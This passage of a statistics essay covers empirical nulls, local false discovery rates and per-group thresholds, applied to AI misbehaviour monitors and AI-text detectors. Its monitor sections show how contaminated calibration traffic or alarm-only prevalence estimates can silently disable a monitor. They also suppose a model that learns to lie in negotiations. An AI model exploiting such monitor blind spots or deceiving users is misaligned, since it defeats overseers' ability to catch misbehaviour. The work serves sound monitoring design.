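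A simulation of this last problem had 2,700 correlated null cases and 300 non-null ones. With a 10% target and the theoretical null, the share of false discoveries averaged 9.1% over 1,000 runs. But it averaged 3% in the 5% of runs with the narrowest central peak, and 29% in the 5% with the widest. An analyst who looked at the width of the peak could therefore often have seen that the 10% target was misleading for the data at hand.

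### How far to trust an empirical null

An empirical null is flexible, but using one makes estimates of the local fdr less precise. In another simulation, with 1,500 cases, Efron found that having to estimate the null raised the typical error in the local fdr at a z-value of 3 from about 8% of its value to about 25%.

Another problem is that more data cannot determine the prevalence if nothing constrains the null distribution. A statistician can move some of the non-null cases into the null distribution, lower the prevalence to match, and fit the scores exactly as well. The zero assumption rules this out by fiat, which is reasonable when non-null cases are rare and mostly score far from 0.

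Benjamini (2008), in *Comment*, objected that researchers often discard cases before the statistician sees them, as they did in the prostate study by removing genes whose activity varied little. This removes null cases from the centre of the distribution and distorts the relation between its centre and its tails, so Benjamini called inferring the tails from the centre "very precarious". He preferred a properly verified theoretical null. In *Rejoinder* (2008), Efron agreed that this would be better but thought it was often unattainable, and he counted the discarding of cases as another reason to distrust the theoretical null.

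*False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution* (Roquain and Verzelen, 2019) later made the limits more exact for n independent cases with a normal null of unknown mean and variance, where the non-null cases could take any values. The ideal method for comparison was the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure applied with the true null. If the number of non-null cases is much larger than n/log n, no method can both control the FDR and detect as much as the ideal one. If the number is much smaller, a simple method can do both by estimating the null's mean and standard deviation in a way that resists outliers, then applying Benjamini–Hochberg.

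Roquain and Verzelen warn against using empirical nulls blindly when around 10% of cases are non-null. Misbehaviour in ordinary traffic is probably much rarer than that, but test sets often contain far more. Their result also assumes that real effects can push scores in either direction. When effects only raise scores, as a monitor's designers intend, the low scores are uncontaminated and the null is easier to estimate.

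### Borrowing strength for a small class

The 82 locations at distance 18 from the back of the brain include some high z-values, although no wave raises the z-values across the whole region. These are too few to estimate a separate null or local fdr, so Efron estimated the pooled fdr from all 15,443 locations and used the 82 only for the correction.

This works if null cases in the class have the same distribution as null cases elsewhere. The class's share of the null cases is then the same at every score. Efron approximated it by the class's share of all cases, 82/15,443 or 0.53%, which gives

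fdr_A(z) ≈ fdr(z) × π_A / π_A(z)

with π_A for that overall share. If the class supplied 2.1% of the cases at some high z-value, four times its overall share, its local fdr there would be a quarter of the pooled one.

The formula relies mostly on the shared-null assumption. If null cases in the class scored higher than elsewhere, the formula would count the shift as real effects. The assumption can be partly checked near 0, where the class's share of cases should be flat. It was flat for the 82 locations, whereas the same check had failed for the front and back halves. But 82 locations are too few to show whether the null tails match as well.

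The approximation also ignores any difference between the class and the whole in how common non-null cases are. If they are more common in the class, the estimate is cautious. If they are rarer, the estimate is too low, but when at least 90% of all cases are null, the true value is at most 11% higher than the estimate.

Efron measured the gain in a simulation with 5,000 cases. The small class had 50 cases, of which 25 were non-null with z-values centred on 2.5. All the other cases were null. Estimating the class's local fdr from its own 1% of the data should give an error about ten times that of the pooled estimate, because errors shrink with the square root of the sample size. Borrowing from the other cases cut this ratio to 1.61 at a z-value of 2.5. However, both classes had the same null in the simulation, so it shows how much assuming a shared null helps only when that assumption is true.

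Efron applied the same method to a study of 10,100 genes in which a pooled analysis had found a single gene. Researchers already knew of 40 genes that become more active under the control of the gene p53. Treating these as a class, Efron found six with a local fdr below 0.10.

Efron also extends the theorem to classes without sharp edges, using weights that fall with distance. For example, a location whose distance from the back of the brain differs by ten units might count half as much as one at the same distance. This avoids an arbitrary boundary, but someone still has to decide how quickly the weights fall.

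### Why separate control adds up, and how much data it takes

Splitting an analysis into parts usually increases the risk of error. The Bonferroni method, for instance, limits the chance of at least one false finding to α by requiring each of N p-values to be below α/N. Splitting the cases into halves and applying the method to each doubles the cutoff and roughly doubles the chance of at least one false finding overall.

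The false discovery rate is better suited to combining classes because it is a proportion. Suppose one class yields 200 findings, 20 of them false, and another yields 50, five of them false. Each has a rate of 10%, and so does the total, with 25 false findings out of 250. The overall rate is an average of the class rates, weighted by the number of findings, so if every class has a rate of q, the whole does too. But an overall rate of q doesn't mean that every class has a rate of q, as the nine findings in the back of the brain showed.

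This argument is exact for the rates in the two-groups model. For rates estimated from data, Efron showed that it holds approximately when the classes are large, but noted that it can fail when a class has very few expected findings.

The size of a class also limits how accurately its tail can be estimated. The estimated false discovery rate has the number of cases observed beyond the cutoff in its denominator, and the relative error of that count is about one divided by the square root of its expected value. With ten expected cases, the error is about 30%. Efron treats ten expected cases as a reasonable minimum, so an analyst working in the top 1% of scores needs a class of about 1,000 cases, and one working in the top 0.1% needs about 10,000. These figures assume that the null is already known, and estimating it adds further error.

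Pooling therefore reduces random error but may give a precise estimate of a rate that applies to none of the classes. One compromise is to subtract the local median from each score and divide by the local spread before pooling, to make the scores more comparable. Efron considered this for the brain data, but the adjusted z-values still differed visibly between regions.

### Ranking cases from different groups together

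Giving every class the same FDR target is valid but wasteful, as Cai and Sun (2009), in *Simultaneous Testing of Grouped Hypotheses*, pointed out. Suppose the weakest finding in one group has a local fdr of 0.30, while a case that just missed the cutoff in another group has 0.20. Swapping them keeps the number of findings the same and lowers the expected number of false ones. Their procedure makes all such swaps at once:

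1. Calculate the local fdr of every case from the null distribution, prevalence and overall score distribution of its own group.
2. Rank the cases from all groups in one list, lowest local fdr first.
3. Accept cases from the top for as long as the average local fdr of the accepted cases stays within the target.

With local fdrs of 0.02, 0.05, 0.13, 0.18 and 0.30, the running averages are 0.02, 0.035, 0.067, 0.095 and 0.136. At a target of 10%, the procedure accepts the first four cases, even though the fourth has an 18% chance of being null. Cai and Sun proved that the procedure controls the overall FDR if the distributions are known. As the number of cases grows, it also misses no more real effects than any other method with the same overall FDR. Estimated distributions give the same result in the limit if the estimates are accurate in every group.

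Cai and Sun also argue that a pooled analysis makes sense only if all groups share a null distribution. In the extreme case, the null distribution of each of two groups is the non-null distribution of the other, so a score can't be interpreted without knowing which group it came from.

They applied three methods to 7,867 California schools, looking for unusual gaps in mathematics results between socially advantaged and disadvantaged students. The z-value divides each school's gap, measured from the typical gap, by its sampling error. Large schools have small sampling errors, so even ordinary differences between them produce extreme z-values. These are the findings at an FDR target of 10%:

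| Schools, by test scores reported | Number of schools | Empirical null | Pooled | Separate | Joint ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 120) | 516 | N(−0.51, 1.27²) | 7 | 15 | 15 |
| Medium (121 to 900) | 6,514 | N(−0.61, 1.54²) | 230 | 173 | 195 |
| Large (over 900) | 837 | N(−0.95, 3.16²) | 249 | 85 | 72 |
| All | 7,867 | | 486 | 273 | 282 |

The pooled analysis produced the most findings, but more than half came from the large schools, which make up about 11% of all schools. A z-value of 5 is 4.3 standard deviations above the null mean for small schools but only 1.9 for large ones. Using a separate null distribution for each group cut the findings among large schools by two thirds and doubled those among small schools. Joint ranking then increased the total by nine findings, or about 3%. In this example, at least, using the right null for each group affected the findings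 far more than optimising the ranking did.

Joint ranking controls only the overall FDR. To make the best use of that overall limit, the procedure allowed a higher rate among medium schools and a lower one among large schools. An analyst can estimate each group's rate by averaging the local fdrs of its accepted cases. Joint ranking suits an analyst who cares only about the total numbers of true and false findings, but one who needs findings to be equally reliable in every group still needs separate targets.

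Real effects may also cluster in a few groups. Sarkar and Zhao (2017), in *Local False Discovery Rate Based Methods for Multiple Testing*, handle this by combining two local false discovery rates, one for the whole group and one for the individual case assuming its group contains real effects. A moderately high score is then stronger evidence in a group with other signs of real effects.

### Whether a local fdr is a probability

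Joint ranking treats the local fdr as the probability that a case is null. Benjamini, who helped to invent the FDR, has reservations about this because the local fdr describes a case with a given score, whereas researchers select every case beyond a cutoff and need to know how reliable the whole selection is. He would therefore use the tail rate to screen cases and report results, and the local rate only to decide which of the selected cases to pursue. Efron saw little practical difference between the two rates but accepted a similar division, using the tail rate to choose the cases and the local rate to grade how certain each one is.

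The grading matters because a list's average can hide very weak findings. In *A frequentist local false discovery rate*, Xiang, Soloff and Fithian (2025) simulated 3,000 tests, 5% of them with real effects. They calculated each test's q-value, the lowest FDR target at which the procedure would accept it. Among tests with a q-value of 25%, about half had no real effect. An earlier draft (Xiang, Soloff and Fithian, 2024) gives an example from psychology experiments that tried to nudge people's behaviour, in which a 10% target accepted 202 results. An estimated 0.6% of the stronger half were false, compared with 22% of the weaker half and about 32% of results close to the cutoff.

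A deeper objection is that a brain location either differs between the two groups of children or it doesn't, so there is no probability to estimate. The two-groups model avoids this by treating the truth about each case as the result of a random draw, but many scientists reject that description. Xiang and colleagues show that the local fdr makes sense without assuming a random draw. They define the local fdr at z as the expected number of null cases with scores near z, divided by the expected number of all cases with scores near z. This ratio is a frequency in a fixed collection of cases and requires no prior.

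The local fdr defined in this way keeps its most useful properties. Under suitable conditions, about a fifth of the cases with a local fdr of 0.2 are null. The local fdr also gives the best cutoff when a false alarm is known to be λ times as bad as a missed effect. The best rule that judges each case by its score alone is then to accept cases with a local fdr of at most 1/(1 + λ), which is 0.2 when λ = 4. With the same λ, a tail rate of 20% would be a poor target, because the harm from the false findings would cancel the whole benefit of the true ones.

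But a frequency is always calculated over a particular collection of cases. Xiang and colleagues note that their interpretation fits only an analyst who does not know, or does not care, which case produced the score. Someone with more information may do better to calculate the frequency in a smaller group. A brain location with a z-value of 3 has a different local fdr depending on whether it is grouped with the whole brain, the front half or the region around the crest. All three can be correct for their own groups. Efron provides tests for whether two classes differ, but no general rule for how finely to divide the cases.

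## A worked calculation for coding, negotiation and fiction

An invented example lets us count each method's mistakes, which the brain and school data do not, because we decide which transcripts are bad. Suppose a monitor scores 100,000 transcripts from three domains. Benign scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every domain, but the mean differs between domains. Misbehaviour adds 3 points to a transcript's score.

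| Domain | Transcripts | Prevalence | Misbehaving | Benign | Mean benign score | Mean misbehaving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80,000 | 1% | 800 | 79,200 | 0 | 3 |
| Negotiation | 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 | 9,950 | 1 | 4 |
| Fiction | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 9,990 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Coding has the lowest benign scores and the most misbehaviour, while fiction has the highest benign scores and the least misbehaviour. The alarm counts below are expected values, so some are fractions.

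### Three ways to set the thresholds

An engineer who has benign examples only from coding would set the threshold at 2.33, the score that 1% of those examples exceed. In negotiation, 2.33 is only 1.33 standard deviations above the benign mean, so the same threshold flags 9.2% of benign transcripts. In fiction, it flags 20.4%. In total, it raises about 3,750 false alarms, more than half of them in fiction.

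Adding 2.33 to each domain's own benign mean gives cuts of 2.33, 3.33 and 3.83. The false-positive rate is 1% in every domain, and the number of false alarms drops to about 990. The detection rate is 75% in every domain, because misbehaviour always adds the same 3 points. But precision falls from 43% in coding to 27% in negotiation and 7% in fiction, because misbehaviour is rarer in the last two.

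The engineer could instead raise an alarm wherever the local fdr, the probability that a transcript with this score is benign, is below 0.5. To find the cut, let u be the distance of a score above its domain's benign mean. At that score, the density of misbehaving transcripts divided by the density of benign ones is

f1 / f0 = exp(−(u − 3)² / 2) / exp(−u² / 2) = exp(3u − 4.5)

The local fdr is 0.5 where the two kinds of transcript are equally common, so π × f1 = (1 − π) × f0, with π for prevalence. Substituting the ratio and taking logarithms gives

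u = 1.5 + ln((1 − π) / π) / 3

In coding, (1 − π)/π is 99 and its logarithm is 4.60, so the cut is 1.5 + 1.53 = 3.03. In negotiation, u is 3.26, and adding the benign mean of 1 gives a cut of 4.26. In fiction, u is 3.80 and the cut is 5.30.

| Rule | Domain | Cut | False alarms | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cut | Coding | 2.33 | 792 | 75% | 43% |
| | Negotiation | 2.33 | 919 | 95% | 4.9% |
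| | Fiction | 2.33 | 2,041 | 99% | 0.5% |
| Equal false-positive rates | Coding | 2.33 | 792 | 75% | 43% |
| | Negotiation | 3.33 | 99.5 | 75% | 27% |
| | Fiction | 3.83 | 99.9 | 75% | 7% |
| Equal local fdr | Coding | 3.03 | 96 | 49% | 80% |
| | Negotiation | 4.26 | 5.5 | 40% | 78% |
| | Fiction | 5.30 | 0.7 | 21% | 75% |

Equal local fdr produces only about 100 false alarms in total, but the monitor catches 412 of the 860 misbehaving transcripts, compared with 645 under equal false-positive rates and 657 under the single cut.

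Under the formula, a one-point error in the benign mean moves the cut by one point, whereas a tenfold error in prevalence moves it by only about 0.77 points.

### Which aim each rule serves

In this example, fiction scores higher for reasons unrelated to harm, so with a single threshold an innocent novelist is 20 times as likely to set off an alarm as an innocent programmer. A single threshold would make sense if the score measured harm directly, so that a score of 2.5 was as dangerous in a story as in a program.

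Equal false-positive rates across tasks protect innocent users by giving them the same risk of an alarm whatever they are doing. Researchers often compare monitors at equal false-positive rates. For example, *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports how much misbehaviour each monitor catches at rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

Equal local fdr suits an operator who wants to keep the total harm from errors low. Under equal false-positive rates, a transcript at the cut has an 11% chance of being bad in coding but only a 1.2% chance in fiction. As with Cai and Sun's swaps, lowering the cut slightly in coding and raising it in fiction would catch more misbehaviour for the same number of false alarms. According to *Covariate powered cross-weighted multiple testing* (2017), the best thresholds make the chance of misbehaviour the same at every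 cut, subject to some technical assumptions. According to *Optimal control of false discovery criteria in the two-group model* (Heller, 2019), a fixed local fdr cutoff is optimal for the marginal FDR, which is the expected number of false alarms divided by the expected number of alarms, but the best cutoff for the ordinary FDR depends on the whole set of scores.

Equal local fdr makes the weakest alarm in each domain equally reliable, but precision still differs slightly, from 80% in coding to 75% in fiction.

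The cutoff of 0.5 is also a choice, and it treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. If a false alarm is λ times as bad as a miss, the best cutoff is 1/(1 + λ), which adds ln(λ)/3 to the formula for u. When the two errors are equally bad, using a 1% false-positive rate for every task is worse than having no monitor, because it gives 991 false alarms and 215 misses, compared with 860 misses without a monitor. Equal local fdr gives about 550 errors.

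Most of that improvement comes from stricter thresholds, not from using a separate prevalence for each domain. Setting the false-positive rate to 0.1% in every domain would give about 560 errors, almost as few. Coding contains 93% of the misbehaviour, so a common rate that suits coding is nearly the best overall.

The gain from correcting for prevalence stays small if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which is probably closer to how a safety team would see it. The right local fdr cutoff is then 10/11, or 0.91, and the cuts fall to 2.26, 3.50 and 4.53. The monitor raises 1,007 false alarms and catches 655 bad transcripts. Counting each miss as ten false alarms, the errors total 3,059, compared with 3,143 for equal false-positive rates of 1% and about 5,780 for the single cut. Correcting for benign scores therefore brings almost all of the benefit, and also correcting for prevalence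 lowers the total by less than 3%. The gain is equally small for Cai and Sun's schools at a strict FDR target of 1%, where joint ranking finds 96 schools and separate analyses find 95.

Although the overall gain is small, the detection rate in fiction falls from 75% to 49%. An operator who thinks misbehaviour in fiction matters as much as misbehaviour in coding might still accept this, because the same reviewers find more misbehaviour elsewhere. But an operator who owes every group of users some minimum level of protection might find the fall in fiction unacceptable.

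### Estimating a domain's benign mean

In practice, an engineer must estimate the benign means, and some domains will have few examples. With 50 benign transcripts, the estimated mean is typically off by 0.14 points, which turns an intended false-positive rate of 1% into one between 0.7% and 1.4%. With five transcripts, the typical error is 0.45 points, and the false-positive rate ranges from 0.3% to 3%.

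Shrinkage reduces this error by using the other domains. Suppose the true benign means of all the domains vary around an overall mean with variance τ², and single transcripts vary within a domain with variance σ². For a domain with n benign transcripts, the estimate is

estimated mean = w × domain average + (1 − w) × overall mean

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

The weight w approaches 1 as the domain gets more data. The empirical part is estimating τ² from the domains themselves, by subtracting the sampling variance, σ²/n, from the variance of their observed averages. Three domains are too few to estimate τ² well, so we assume the monitor covers dozens, with an overall mean of 0.8 and τ = 0.75.

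If five benign stories happen to average 2.1, the weight is 0.5625/(0.5625 + 0.2), or 0.74, and the estimate is 0.74 × 2.1 + 0.26 × 0.8 = 1.76, which is closer to the true mean of 1.5. Averaged over domains, shrinkage with five transcripts reduces the squared error by 26%. With 50 transcripts the weight is 0.97, and the reduction is only 3%. Shrinkage helps so little here because the domains differ so much that scores from one are of little use in estimating the mean of another.

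Shrinkage can also make the estimate for an unusual domain worse. If a domain's true benign mean is 3, shrinkage with five transcripts puts the estimate 0.58 points too low on average. A cut that is 0.58 points too low has a false-positive rate of 4% instead of 1%.

### The tail is harder than the centre

Shrinkage improves the estimate of the mean, but setting a threshold in the tail also requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. Suppose one benign story in twenty is a crime story and scores 2 points higher than the rest. The average benign score rises only from 1.5 to 1.6. An engineer who knew that average exactly, but still assumed a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, would set the threshold at 3.93 to get a 1% false-positive rate. The actual rate would be 2.4%. Re-estimating the standard deviation as well would reduce it only to 1.7%.

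The error is larger at higher cuts. A local fdr of 0.5 would now put the cut at 5.40, where the normal curve predicts 0.7 false alarms in fiction. The crime stories would actually produce about 15, and the monitor would catch only about two of the ten bad transcripts.

Data from coding and negotiation cannot reveal this problem, because they contain no crime stories. Fiction data reveal it only if the sample is large. In a sample of 50 benign stories, an average of 0.5 score above the true 1% cut, and most such samples contain none. The engineer could apply shrinkage to the tail itself by combining each domain's false-positive rate with the average rate across domains. But when a domain has almost no scores in the tail, the result mostly reflects the other domains.

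Equal local fdr also requires the distribution of scores for misbehaving transcripts. The example assumes that misbehaviour adds 3 points in every task, but ten bad stories among 10,000 are too few to check this. Efron's method needs only a count of all the scores near the cut, but about 2.8 of the 10,000 stories would score above 5.30, fewer than his minimum of ten. Reaching ten would take about 35,000 stories.

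### Estimating prevalence from audits

An operator can estimate prevalence by having people read a random sample of transcripts. If all 50 fiction transcripts in a sample are clean, the raw estimate is zero. The formula for u then gives an infinite cutoff, so the monitor would never raise an alarm in fiction.

A beta prior prevents this. A Beta(a, b) distribution describes what the operator believes about a proportion before the audit, and its mean is a/(a + b). After an audit of n transcripts that finds s bad ones, the estimate becomes

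estimated prevalence = (a + s) / (a + b + n)

A Beta(1, 99) prior has a mean of 1% and is equivalent to 100 earlier audits, one of which found a bad transcript. After 50 clean audits, the estimate is 1/150, or 0.67%. The operator can base the prior on prevalence in other domains, which makes this another form of shrinkage.

*Bayesian-Agent* (2026) applies this formula to the success rates of an agent's skills, and shows that the shrunken rate has a lower squared error than the raw rate when the true rate is in a broad middle range. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses a related model to make scores more stable for benchmark tasks with few questions.

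Shrinkage may not help when misbehaviour is rare. With a Beta(1, 99) prior and 50 audits, it reduces the typical error for negotiation, where the true prevalence is 0.5%, from 1.0 to 0.47 percentage points. For fiction, where the true prevalence is 0.1%, it raises the typical error from 0.45 to 0.62 points, because the prior mean is ten times too high. The estimate for fiction would fall to 0.1% only after 900 audits that find no misbehaviour.

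After 50 clean audits, a 90% range for prevalence is still wide, from about 0.03% to 2%. The cuts at the two ends of this range differ by about 1.4 points, nearly the gap between the benign means for coding and fiction in this example.

### When the calibration data contain misbehaviour

The calculation so far has used transcripts known to be benign, which take work to collect. The engineer might instead use ordinary traffic, assuming that almost all of it is harmless. She would then take the mean and standard deviation of all the scores in a domain and put the cut 2.33 standard deviations above the mean.

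Suppose 30% of negotiation transcripts now misbehave, perhaps because a new version of the model has learned to lie to the other side. The mean of all the scores is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9. Their variance is 1 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 3² = 2.89, so the standard deviation is 1.7. The cut moves from 3.33 to 1.9 + 2.33 × 1.7 = 5.85, and the detection rate falls from 75% to 3%.

| Share of negotiation transcripts that misbehave | 1% cut from all traffic | Detection rate |
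|---|---|---|
| 0% (benign calibration set) | 3.33 | 75% |
| 1% | 3.46 | 71% |
| 5% | 3.93 | 53% |
| 10% | 4.43 | 33% |
| 30% | 5.85 | 3% |

Contamination is nearly harmless at 1%, but it disables the monitor when misbehaviour is common. The failure would also be hard to notice, because the monitor would flag 95 of the 10,000 transcripts, close to the 1% an operator would expect from a healthy domain, while missing 2,905 bad ones. Using ranks instead of a normal curve would not help, because a rule that flags the top 1% of traffic flags 100 transcripts and can therefore catch at most 100 of the 3,000 bad ones.

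Estimates that resist outliers help only a little at this level. Replacing the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with an estimate based on the median distance from the median, gives a cut of 5.47 and a detection rate of 7%.

An empirical null fitted only around the peak of the histogram does much better here. With enough data, it recovers a mean of 1.01 and a standard deviation of 1.02, which gives a detection rate of 73%. This works because the bad transcripts form a separate hump 3 points away. If misbehaviour added only 1.5 points, the two humps would merge, and the same method would reduce the detection rate from 20% to 6%. Efron's theory assumes that at least 90% of cases are null, and an operator who relies on raw traffic cannot know whether this is true.

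### When prevalence comes only from alarms

People usually read the transcripts that raise alarms, so the easiest estimate of prevalence is the number of confirmed alarms divided by the total number of transcripts. Even if reviewers never make a mistake, this estimate counts every case the monitor missed as benign.

In coding, the cut of 3.03 catches 390 of the 800 bad transcripts. An operator who looks only at alarms would estimate the prevalence at 0.49% instead of 1%. Putting this estimate into the formula raises the cut to 3.27, which catches 39% of the misbehaviour in the next batch and lowers the estimate to 0.39%. If the operator keeps updating the cut this way, the detection rate settles at about 35% and the estimated prevalence at 0.35%, and the operator never sees the missed transcripts that would show the cut is too high.

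The problem is worse for fiction, where the expected number of confirmed cases falls from 2.1 in the first batch to 0.9 in the second and 0.6 in the third. As soon as a batch has no confirmed cases, the estimated rate is zero and the alarms stop permanently. A beta prior delays this but does not prevent it, because a prior equivalent to 100 transcripts has little effect when the operator has wrongly recorded 10,000 as checked.

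Reading the alarms more carefully does not solve the problem, because alarms alone contain no information about misbehaviour that raised none. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) tested a method for finding a monitor's false alarms, using 4,054 alarms of which 638 were false. When reviewers could check only 5% of the alarms, the method found 42% more false ones than an earlier method did. This can save reviewers' time and improve the estimate of precision.

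The operator can fix this by auditing some transcripts at random, whatever their scores. If 30% of negotiation transcripts misbehaved, auditing 50 of them at random would turn up about 15 cases, and the chance of finding none would be negligible. With the Beta(1, 99) prior, the estimated rate would be 16/150, or 10.7%. This is still far too low, because the prior is too confident, but it is high enough to alert the operator. The audited transcripts can also go into a clean calibration set.

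When misbehaviour is rare, an operator has to read many randomly chosen transcripts to find a few bad ones. The operator can read fewer by auditing high-scoring transcripts more often and weighting each audited transcript by one divided by its chance of selection. In negotiation at the original prevalence of 0.5%, about 268 transcripts score above 3, including 42 of the 50 bad ones. The operator could read all of these and a random 200 of the other 9,732. Each bad transcript found among the 200 would count as about 49, so the estimate of how many bad transcripts score 3 or lower would still be rough. The sample could reveal widespread misbehaviour among low-scoring transcripts, but it could not measure a handful of cases.

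The next step has a precedent in medicine. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) corrects patients' risk scores in a new setting by adding the same constant to the log-odds of every score, chosen so that the average corrected risk equals the observed prevalence in a labelled pilot group. It then keeps the constant fixed, sets the thresholds on a second group of patients and measures the results on a third, because testing a threshold on the data used to set it overstates its performance.

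### How close published monitors come

No published misbehaviour monitor appears to combine shrunken benign means, audited prevalence and a common local fdr cutoff. Some monitoring work sets thresholds from benign data alone. For example, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) does this for probes on agents, with false-positive budgets of 5% and 10%.

The closest test of prevalence correction comes from Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask Jev*. They asked Jev, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities, whether transcripts showed failures such as deception, prompt injection or reward hacking. Over all the benchmarks together, Jev's average probability was 34%, close to the true failure rate of 36%. But within a typical benchmark, the two differed by 12.5 percentage points. On the social bias benchmarks, the average probability was 35% and the failure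 rate was 90%.

Guo and colleagues then tried to correct for prevalence without labels, using expectation–maximisation. This method starts with a guess at the prevalence, adjusts every probability to fit that guess, takes the average of the adjusted probabilities as the new guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. The correction lowered the median F1 score, which combines precision and the detection rate, from 0.706 to between 0.571 and 0.690, depending on the version.

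The invented example suggests a likely reason, which is that the method assumes only prevalence differs between domains. If an engineer fitted the score distributions on coding and applied the method to negotiation, it would treat the higher benign scores there as extra misbehaviour and estimate the prevalence at about 21% instead of 0.5%. The cut for a local fdr of 0.5 would then be 1.93 instead of 4.26, and the monitor would flag nearly 18% of benign negotiation transcripts. An engineer should therefore correct the benign scores before estimating prevalence from unlabelled traffic.

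Choosing a threshold for each benchmark from ten labelled transcripts worked better, raising the median F1 from 0.706 to 0.793. However, it lowered F1 by 0.025 on the benchmarks with the most trustworthy labels. Pulling each fitted threshold towards the common one might avoid some of this loss. An operator would also learn much less from ten labels in ordinary traffic than in these benchmarks, because at a prevalence of 1%, ten random transcripts contain no misbehaviour about 90% of the time.

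*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) uses one part of the method. It adjusts the predicted odds that an agent will succeed for the change in success rate between training and test. It calculates that change from the true test labels, so the adjustment can diagnose errors but could not run in a live system.

Warnick (2025), in *Decision Theory for Large Scale Outlier Detection Using Aleatoric Uncertainty*, recalculates a threshold at every time step to control a Bayesian false discovery rate in computer security signals. The simulation had 1,000 signals at each of 2,000 time steps, and 2.5% of the values were outliers. With strict targets, precision and detection were better than with fixed thresholds, but overall accuracy was worse in nearly every case. Because the signals were all simulated, the results do not show how well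 the method would work on a language model's transcripts.

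## Detectors of AI-written text with thresholds for each genre

Schools, publishers and websites use detectors that score how likely a text is to have been written by a language model. The statistical problem is the same as for a misbehaviour monitor, with human writing in place of benign behaviour and AI writing in place of misbehaviour. Each genre, such as news or poetry, is a domain. Researchers can collect thousands of human texts, so they have been able to test separate thresholds for different groups of text on a large scale.

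Detector scores for human writing vary widely by genre. *MoSEs* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of −0.2 for human news articles and +1.0 for human dialogues, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 0.6. A higher score means the text looks more like AI writing. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, a threshold that flags 5% of human news will flag just over half of human dialogues.

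### One threshold for eight genres

Much of this research uses *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built from about 15,000 human documents in eight genres: scientific abstracts, book summaries, news, poetry, recipes, Reddit posts, film reviews and Wikipedia articles. Each genre has just under 2,000 documents, except film reviews, which has 1,143. The benchmark also includes texts that eleven language models wrote on the same subjects, and versions edited to fool detectors, bringing the total to more than six million texts.

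Many detectors came with a default threshold. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) cites RAID as showing that these defaults often gave "dangerously high" false-positive rates. On the paper's own collection of 15 kinds of text, two leading detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, flagged 9.8% and 7.7% of human texts in their original configurations. In RAID, Dugan and colleagues instead set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of human texts, but one commercial detector, ZeroGPT, flagged at least 16.9% at every threshold.

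A low overall rate can still hide a higher one in some genres. Cui, Meng and Tang (2026), in *NormDetect*, tested this with a much stricter target of 0.1%. They took 3,000 human texts from RAID, 375 per genre, and set one threshold for each detector. They then counted false alarms among 7,521 other human texts, 1,000 per genre except for film reviews, which had 521. At exactly 0.1%, a detector would flag one text per 1,000. These are the counts for six of the detectors, some of them in adapted versions:

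| Detector | Abstracts | Books | News | Poetry | Recipes | Reddit | Reviews | Wikipedia | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars, cleaned text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| NormDetect | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 2 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| AdaDetectGPT | 2 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| DivEye | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
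| Luminol | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 26 |

For some detectors the rate in the worst genre is eight to ten times the target. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of eight or more flagged texts against zero, as between poetry and Wikipedia for Fast-DetectGPT, but it could easily explain Binoculars' gap of three against zero. The worst genre also depends on the detector. AdaDetectGPT flags nine poems and one book summary, while Luminol flags ten book summaries and no poems. A developer therefore can't find the difficult genres for one detector and assume they are the same for another.

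The threshold is also imprecise because, with 3,000 texts and a 0.1% target, it depends on roughly the three highest-scoring human texts. If all three happen to be poems, the threshold for all eight genres is based only on poetry.

To check each genre, Cui and colleagues calculated an upper bound on its false-positive rate, which is the highest true rate at which so few false alarms would still have a 5% chance of occurring. A detector passes if the bound is at most 1% in every genre. With 1,000 texts, the bound is 0.30% if there are no false alarms and 0.77% if there are three, so the test cannot confirm the 0.1% target in any genre. Confirming it would take about 3,000 human texts in the genre with no false alarms.

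The bound is also higher for genres with fewer test texts, even at the same false-alarm rate. DeBERTa, a language model that Cui and colleagues trained as a detector, caught 82.8% of AI texts with seven false alarms overall. Binoculars had the same number of false alarms and caught 50.5%. Yet DeBERTa failed the test, because two of its false alarms were among the 521 film reviews, which gives a bound of 1.20%. With 1,000 reviews and the same false-alarm rate, DeBERTa would have had about four false alarms and a bound of 0.91%, and would have passed.

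### Using the genre in the score

NormDetect keeps one threshold but uses the genre to calculate the score. It starts from Binoculars, which measures how surprising a text is to one language model relative to how much the predictions of two related models differ. Before scoring, it cleans the text by replacing look-alike letters and deleting invisible characters. It then combines the Binoculars score with the output of a small classifier trained for the text's genre:

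score = 0.6 × standardised Binoculars score + 0.4 × standardised genre classifier output

Each genre classifier uses eight statistics, such as the text's length and how evenly its surprising words are spread. It measures them relative to the genre's average, so a recipe doesn't look suspicious just for being as formulaic as other recipes. Cui and colleagues chose the weight of 0.4 by testing several weights on training data. They kept only the weights at which the detector flagged at most 0.5% of human texts in every part of the data, then picked the one at which it caught the most AI text.

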